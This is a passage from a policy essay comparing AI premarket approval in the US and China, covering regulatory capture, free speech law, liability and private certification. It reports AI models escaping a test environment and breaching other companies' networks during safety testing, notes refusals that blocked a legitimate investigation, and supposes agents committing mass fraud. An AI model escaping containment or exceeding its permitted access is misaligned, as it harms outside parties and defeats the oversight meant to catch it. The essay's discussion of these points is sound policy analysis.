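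The senators feared that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. They cited a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. This is weak evidence, because investors could have had other reasons to buy, and a share price doesn't show how many customers switched. Their second example is more concrete. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the network of another company, which had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The refusals came from the same kind of safeguards that Anthropic had just tightened to get Fable 5 back.

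The July break-in also shows that these reviews missed harm done before a public release is considered. The models did the damage during an internal evaluation. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early August, Meta had become the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

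### A private rulebook and a new task force

The agencies finished the voluntary framework around its August deadline. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Smaller laboratories complained. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release the framework.

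Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train models to pass them. Those risks don't apply to the deadlines, the names of the deciding officials or the steps for disputing a decision. Without this information, a small developer can't plan a release, while its largest competitors have been shown the rules in person.

The White House then moved further towards agreement with the industry. On 29 September it unveiled another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an industry accord, and the vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman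 of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle fast-moving AI. Counted from that day, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) calls the questions extremely thorny and the time short.

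In early December, the American practice still rested on an unpublished framework, company promises and the precedent of the June letter. By then Adam Schiff, one of the five senators, had announced the MONITOR Act, which would make the practice a legal requirement.

### How China registers chatbots

China's rules are older and more regular. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any generative AI service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, officials apply this to most public chatbots. The measures do not cover research, use inside a company or services not offered to the public in mainland China.

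The company does the first round of testing itself or hires someone to do it. A technical standard from February 2024, known as TC260-003, tells it how. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. A national standard with a similar structure replaced it in November 2025. The main tests of the 2024 version have numerical pass marks:

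| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last row resembles the FDA's idea that a device that refuses too much also fails. This makes it harder for a company to pass by having its chatbot avoid every mention of history or politics.

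The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, so it offers weak protection against any single risk. A company's question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the more sensitive risks, those about socialist values and discrimination, but as few as 20 on each of the less sensitive ones. A model could answer all 20 badly and lose just one percentage point.

The company submits its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the service and pass the file to the central office, which makes the final decision. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials asked the models their own questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. A company must pass the published tests, but that may not be enough to win approval.

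A company that builds an application on a model that has already passed can use a lighter registration with the provincial office. This is one way to handle a maths tutor and a symptom checker that share a model. The state examines the model once, as part of a service, and requires less of the products built on it. This works because the main concern is what the model will say about forbidden subjects, which is much the same in every product, unlike the chance of missing a heart attack.

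### How many pass, and how long it takes

By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The 2024 rate of about 20 a month is evidence against the objection that no government could process AI models in quantity, but it shows only that a government can run a quick test at scale. Asking a chatbot a thousand questions takes a day or so, whereas an uplift trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months. The United States would, however, have far fewer frontier models to review.

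The CAC publishes the names of the services it approves but not those it rejects, so outsiders cannot calculate its rejection rate or learn why it rejected a particular service.

Delays are also hard to estimate. The measures set no deadline for a decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, that the company asked its peers what to change, and that the process took months. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August. That gap overstates the length of the review, because the measures had been in force for only 16 days and Baidu was still improving the product during part of the 168 days.

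Published standards have not removed the guesswork from the Chinese system. They list what to test, which is more than OpenAI knew in June 2026, but they do not bind the official who asks the final questions. A permanent agency with a rulebook can still make arbitrary decisions, as a hurried White House can, if nobody has to give reasons.

Registration has not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the best in the world. One explanation is that a developer can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad without registering it. The measures also don't require separate approval to publish a model's weights. The system therefore places little burden on research but gives little protection against a dangerous open-weight model. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report.

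### Whether anyone was safer

The Chinese test mainly screens for political content. Its list of 31 risks does not mention help with building a pathogen or breaking into a network. The 2024 standard does urge companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these abilities.

China's screening probably works as intended on political topics. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and the Chinese models refused far more often. Censored training data may explain some of the gap. The finding concerns government control over speech, which many people would count among the harms of an approval system. It does not apply to pathogens, where a model has to withhold a skill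 from an expert who keeps trying to get it.

For the American cases, a fair estimate of the harm prevented would start with what attackers could have done with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July that they could not do with other models. Anthropic says they could have done nothing more, at least by the reported method. The government has not said. For GPT-5.6, it is not public whether reviewers found a fault during the 13 days or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. If the reviewers found nothing, the delay prevented no harm, though it may still have been a reasonable precaution.

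A period without a catastrophe after a review would not show whether the review worked. Countries with no review have also had no AI catastrophe, and two or three weeks is too short a time to expect one. Regulators could provide better evidence by publishing, after a safe interval, what each review found and what the developer changed as a result. The closest example so far is Anthropic's description of its new classifier, but that comes from the company under review.

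## Political control, industry influence and alternatives to a veto

Whoever can block the release of an AI model has power over some of the most valuable companies in the world. Critics of premarket approval expect those companies to gain influence over the regulator, or politicians to use it against companies they dislike. In the United States, critics also object on constitutional grounds, because blocking a release may restrict speech. Many critics think other rules could reduce the dangers of AI without giving anyone a veto.

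### Why a large company might want a licence

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes that soon after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent a similar message. They may have feared the technology, or they may have favoured licensing because it would cost small rivals proportionally more. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* accepts that Altman's worries are probably sincere, but adds that his request surprised economists less than most people.

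Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson explain in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* how large companies could benefit without any corruption. Neither an agency that regulates a single industry nor the companies already in it want newcomers to disrupt the existing arrangements. Companies that help draft the first rules can also favour requirements that they can afford and their rivals cannot.

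*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from other licensed fields. This includes a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug to market, and a study in which makers of novel high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The paper also reports that states where doctors' groups lobbied more were more likely to require licences for health-care jobs.

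The drug figure covers all research and development, so it doesn't show how much of the barrier comes from approval. The evidence on job licensing is mixed. Some studies found that licensing improved the quality of care in previously unregulated health occupations, while others found that quality improved less each time the requirements were tightened.

If approval left only a few developers, the public could lose some safety as well as competition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that when thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker can exploit the same flaw in all of them. If every employer screens applicants with that model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job anywhere. The model's developer would also have unusual influence over what people can say and what they come to believe.

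These are real drawbacks, but the cost of training frontier models may produce the same concentration without any licence. Supporters of approval also face a trade-off. If approval works best where a few large firms dominate, as Carpenter and Ezell suspect, a rule that helped small developers compete could make the regulator's job harder.

### How established firms can gain without capture

Large companies' success under an approval regime does not prove that they control it. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models an agency that learns about a product as evidence arrives and must decide when it knows enough to approve it. In the model, political pressure on the agency varies, and early entrants can gain even though no producer has captured the agency.

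Patients with no treatment for their disease will press the drug agency for a quick decision on the first one. Once they have one drug, they have less reason to campaign for a second, so the agency can wait longer for evidence about it. An AI agency might similarly hurry its review of the first model that could find dangerous software flaws, then take months over a similar model from a smaller company. The smaller company would suspect favouritism, but no one could tell from the waiting times alone whether it was right.

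Capture and the disadvantages faced by late entrants need different remedies. Barring officials from taking jobs with companies they have reviewed would address capture but would not help a late entrant. A deadline that applied to every applicant, or free help with designing tests, would help late entrants more.

Carpenter's later book on the FDA, *Reputation and Power*, gives a reason to expect some resistance to industry capture. *Regulator Status* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's summary of the book, that the FDA seeks to preserve and extend its reputation. Officials who care about that reputation have a reason to refuse even a powerful company if approving its product might lead to a public disaster. But the same motive can make officials too slow, and a new AI agency would start with no reputation to protect, at the time when companies would be trying hardest to shape its rules.

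Pressure could also come from outside the AI industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, worries more about the lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose work AI could replace. They might, for example, ask the agency to require that a licensed professional check a model's advice. A regulator with broad powers over general-purpose models would give these groups a single place to lobby. If the law let the regulator consider only a short list of grave dangers, the groups would have much less to ask for.

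### Using approval to punish a company

Officials could interfere for political reasons without pressure from lobbyists. Londoño expects an approval agency to punish companies the administration dislikes, and thinks the risk is especially high for products that can create expressive content. An official who objected to a chatbot's political answers could delay its approval and cite safety as the reason.

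The FDA's handling of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, shows that political pressure can affect decisions even under a mature approval law. In 2003 the maker applied to sell it without a prescription, and the agency's advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, but the FDA refused in 2004. In 2009 a federal judge found that political pressure had affected how the agency handled the drug. In 2011 the agency was ready to remove the remaining age limit on sales without a prescription, but the health secretary overruled it. The same judge ordered the limit lifted in 2013.

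Supporters of approval usually answer that the law can require published reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. Published reasons would let outsiders check whether the agency had treated two companies with similar test results alike. A deadline would stop officials from punishing a company by never deciding. An appeal would put the case before a judge who does not work for the administration, although the Plan B case shows that this may take too long. Even a one-year appeal would leave a winning developer with the right to sell an outdated model, so an AI law would need to make courts rule within weeks.

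These safeguards are weaker where the standard is vague or the evidence is classified, because a hostile official could give a respectable reason for refusing many models. Tests and passing marks agreed in advance would protect a developer better than a right to read the reasons for a refusal afterwards.

Rejecting an approval law would not keep politics out either. In June 2026, the government used export controls to stop two models without such a law. In a conversation with Lawfare, Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting before release. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, draw a similar conclusion from the "major questions" doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance. A statute would give officials more power than they now clearly have, but Congress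 could use it to define the grounds for refusing a model and to close off informal ways of blocking one.

### Whether stopping a release restricts speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the test from that case is whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a district judge decided that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb met that test, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

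A regulator could rarely prove that much about an unreleased model. The legality of an approval rule therefore depends on whether a model counts as speech and whether courts would apply the less demanding rules for licences.

The leading cases on computer code began with encryption, which the government once treated as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed an export licence to publish the source code (the version of a program that people write and read) of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his code was speech, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the decision is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court agreed that source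 code is protected but held that judges must also consider what the code can do.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking the encryption on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was partly expressive, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

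Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI by dividing a model into parts. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, because people don't communicate through these long lists of numbers, which mostly function as instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect the text that people produce with a model, partly because it is the user's own speech and partly because listeners have a right to receive it. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965, when it protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda by post. So even if weights are not speech, a developer could argue that a ban on releasing them takes away a tool that people use to speak.

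If a court accepted that argument, it would turn to the rules for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema manager had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. From this and related cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. The official decides promptly.
3. A court can review the decision.
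4. The government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

An agency could satisfy the first three with good rules and enough staff. The fourth conflicts with premarket approval as the FDA practises it, because the FDA puts the burden of proof on the company. If courts applied *Freedman* in full, an AI agency might have to prove that a model was dangerous, which would make the approval rule more like a power to block.

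The Supreme Court has not required all of the *Freedman* procedures for "content-neutral" rules, meaning rules that do not depend on what the speaker says. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, it still required adequate standards for officials and the possibility of court review. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network looks content-neutral, since it measures what the model does. But a test of whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen depends on the content of its answers, so a court might demand that the rule be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

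That standard is hard but not impossible to meet. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two organisations on its terrorist list. The government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support restrictions on help with biological weapons, but that judges may be more sceptical of the risk that AI could escape human control.

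As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech or whether the First Amendment covers a language model's output. Scher and others, writing that month, concluded that a carefully written approval law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, though they also favour such restrictions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, presents a later version of their paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, as a starting point for further work. Existing cases are clearer about political misuse. An agency would almost certainly lose in court if it refused a model for criticising the president, but it could cite precedents for refusing one because of its hacking ability.

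### Liability after harm

Some critics would let developers release what they like but make them pay for the harm they cause. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be careful and leaves them free to choose the cheapest precautions. This is already the default system for American AI development, according to Ball, although courts have yet to settle the details.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison between liability and advance regulation. It depends on four questions, whose answers vary by AI product.

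| Question | If yes, this favours | Bad advice from a symptom checker | Help with an engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company know more about the risk than a regulator could? | Liability | Usually | About the model, but perhaps not about the attackers |
| Could the harm exceed what the company can pay? | Advance regulation | Rarely | Yes |
| Could the company cause harm without facing a lawsuit? | Advance regulation | Sometimes | Yes, if nobody can trace the help to one model |
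| Would checking everyone in advance cost much more than dealing with the few who cause harm? | Liability | Possibly, with many small products | Less likely, with few frontier developers |

The second question is the most important for catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of harm can pay for only a tenth of it. Suppose the company could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would cut the chance of this disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm (0.005 × $500 billion), so the public would want the company to buy it. But the company can lose only $50 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by just $250 million (0.005 × $50 billion). A company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it.

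The largest developers are worth far more than $50 billion, so lawsuits should deter them better than they deter a start-up with a dangerous model and little money. The law could require smaller developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand precautions. But insurers need some idea of the risk before they can set a price. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, unpredictable court awards left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment unable to afford or even find insurance.

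Ball also objects to making developers pay when their customers misuse a model. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks AI will become a similarly basic service. He expects lawyers to pursue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If it harmed an American, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed. He also considers even successful lawsuits wasteful, since by his figures only about half the money reaches the victims.

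The telephone comparison is only partly convincing, because a model may write a fraudster's words rather than just carry them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also often detect and refuse requests for help with fraud. Ball himself would keep developers liable if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

### Rules for particular uses

Thierer and Chilson prefer relying on agencies that already know the fields in which people use AI. The road-safety agency, for example, can order the recall of a dangerous car whether the fault is in its brakes or its software. They see little to gain from a single AI agency, because officials can understand how a neural network works without knowing how much risk is acceptable in policing or in music. They argue that an agency with authority over every use of AI would become a "shadow legislator". Like IBM's Christina Montgomery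 in 2023, they would fill any gaps by strengthening existing agencies.

Their approach has the same weakness as hers. It works better for banks than against criminals. Ball imagines AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Police would have to investigate each fraud separately, while the developer would have little or no duty to act, even though one change by it might have stopped them all.

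Rules about use can also become expensive if they require paperwork in advance. A licence for frontier models would directly burden a handful of developers, but a duty to assess every important use could fall on every employer, landlord and hospital that buys an AI product. Solow-Niederman (2020), in *Administering Artificial Intelligence*, doubts both approaches because AI's speed, complexity and unpredictability strain existing agencies and would also strain a new "FDA for algorithms". She suggests regulating training data.

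### Disclosure and audits

The law could also require developers to publish information about their models and let outsiders check it. Customers, investors and journalists could then put pressure on careless companies, and prosecutors and regulators would have evidence if a company broke the law. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief based on Guha and colleagues' research, warns that licensing could hinder useful safety research by burdening groups with little money. It is more favourable to incident reporting and to outside audits with government oversight.

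The value of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Guha and colleagues cite randomised trials of pollution audits, in which auditors reported more truthfully when they were not paid by the company they were checking. Early AI audits are not encouraging. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil-rights audit. But it appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined, and it required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the report. Pymetrics, another hiring company, framed the questions for its own audit and lobbied for the New York City law that made such audits compulsory.

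New York had to delay enforcing that law twice while it worked out what an audit should measure. Thierer and Chilson think this problem is permanent, because an auditor cannot prove the right balance between privacy, accuracy and safety the way an accountant can add up a ledger. Their argument is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran.

Supervision can improve audits without making them reliable, as it has in accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Research has found that the board's inspections improved auditors' work, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed for 2022.

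Even a perfect audit could reveal a danger without stopping the release, as could the government testing in S.2938. An approval agency would also need honest auditors, so better audits would support an approval system as much as they would substitute for one.

### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball proposes voluntary safety checks, with legal protection as the incentive. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one, submit to a yearly audit and, if it passed, receive protection from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers without a certificate could carry on as they do now.

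Ball expects competition to keep the checks cheap and to encourage new methods, such as using AI agents to monitor compliance. His proposal builds on work by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their version requires companies to choose a private regulator, while Ball's makes this optional.

Developers may choose the most lenient certifier, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky mortgage securities also paid to have them rated. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores violations, and every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier that also approved careless ones.

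That threat would be credible against a small certifier, but if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to expose all of those developers to lawsuits at once. In Ball's example, revocation also comes after a model has caused a major harm, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. Certifiers would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of these people would have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making staff sell such shares and limiting the proportion who have worked in the industry.

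The bargain also has an economic weakness. Ball would allow legislators to end the protection above some level of damage, such as $500 million. Developers would be safe from smaller claims, which they could afford to pay and which deter them well, but liable for the largest disasters, for which they could pay only part of the cost. Certification would have to replace the lost deterrent for small harms and provide most of the deterrent for large ones, yet a developer with a dangerous model could decline to take part.

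### Approval and lawsuits together

Drug companies in the United States are subject to both premarket approval and liability. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval coexists with other kinds of regulation in many industries, and that evidence for one does not rule out another. The FDA approved Vioxx, but Merck still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits over it. Liability gave the company a reason to care about dangers that the agency had missed.

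How far approval should protect a company from lawsuits is a separate decision, and American law treats drugs and devices differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed full premarket approval. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician sue the maker of an anti-nausea drug that had caused her to lose an arm, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. An AI law that followed the device rule would make approval more attractive to developers but would give them less reason to look for dangers that the regulator had not asked about.
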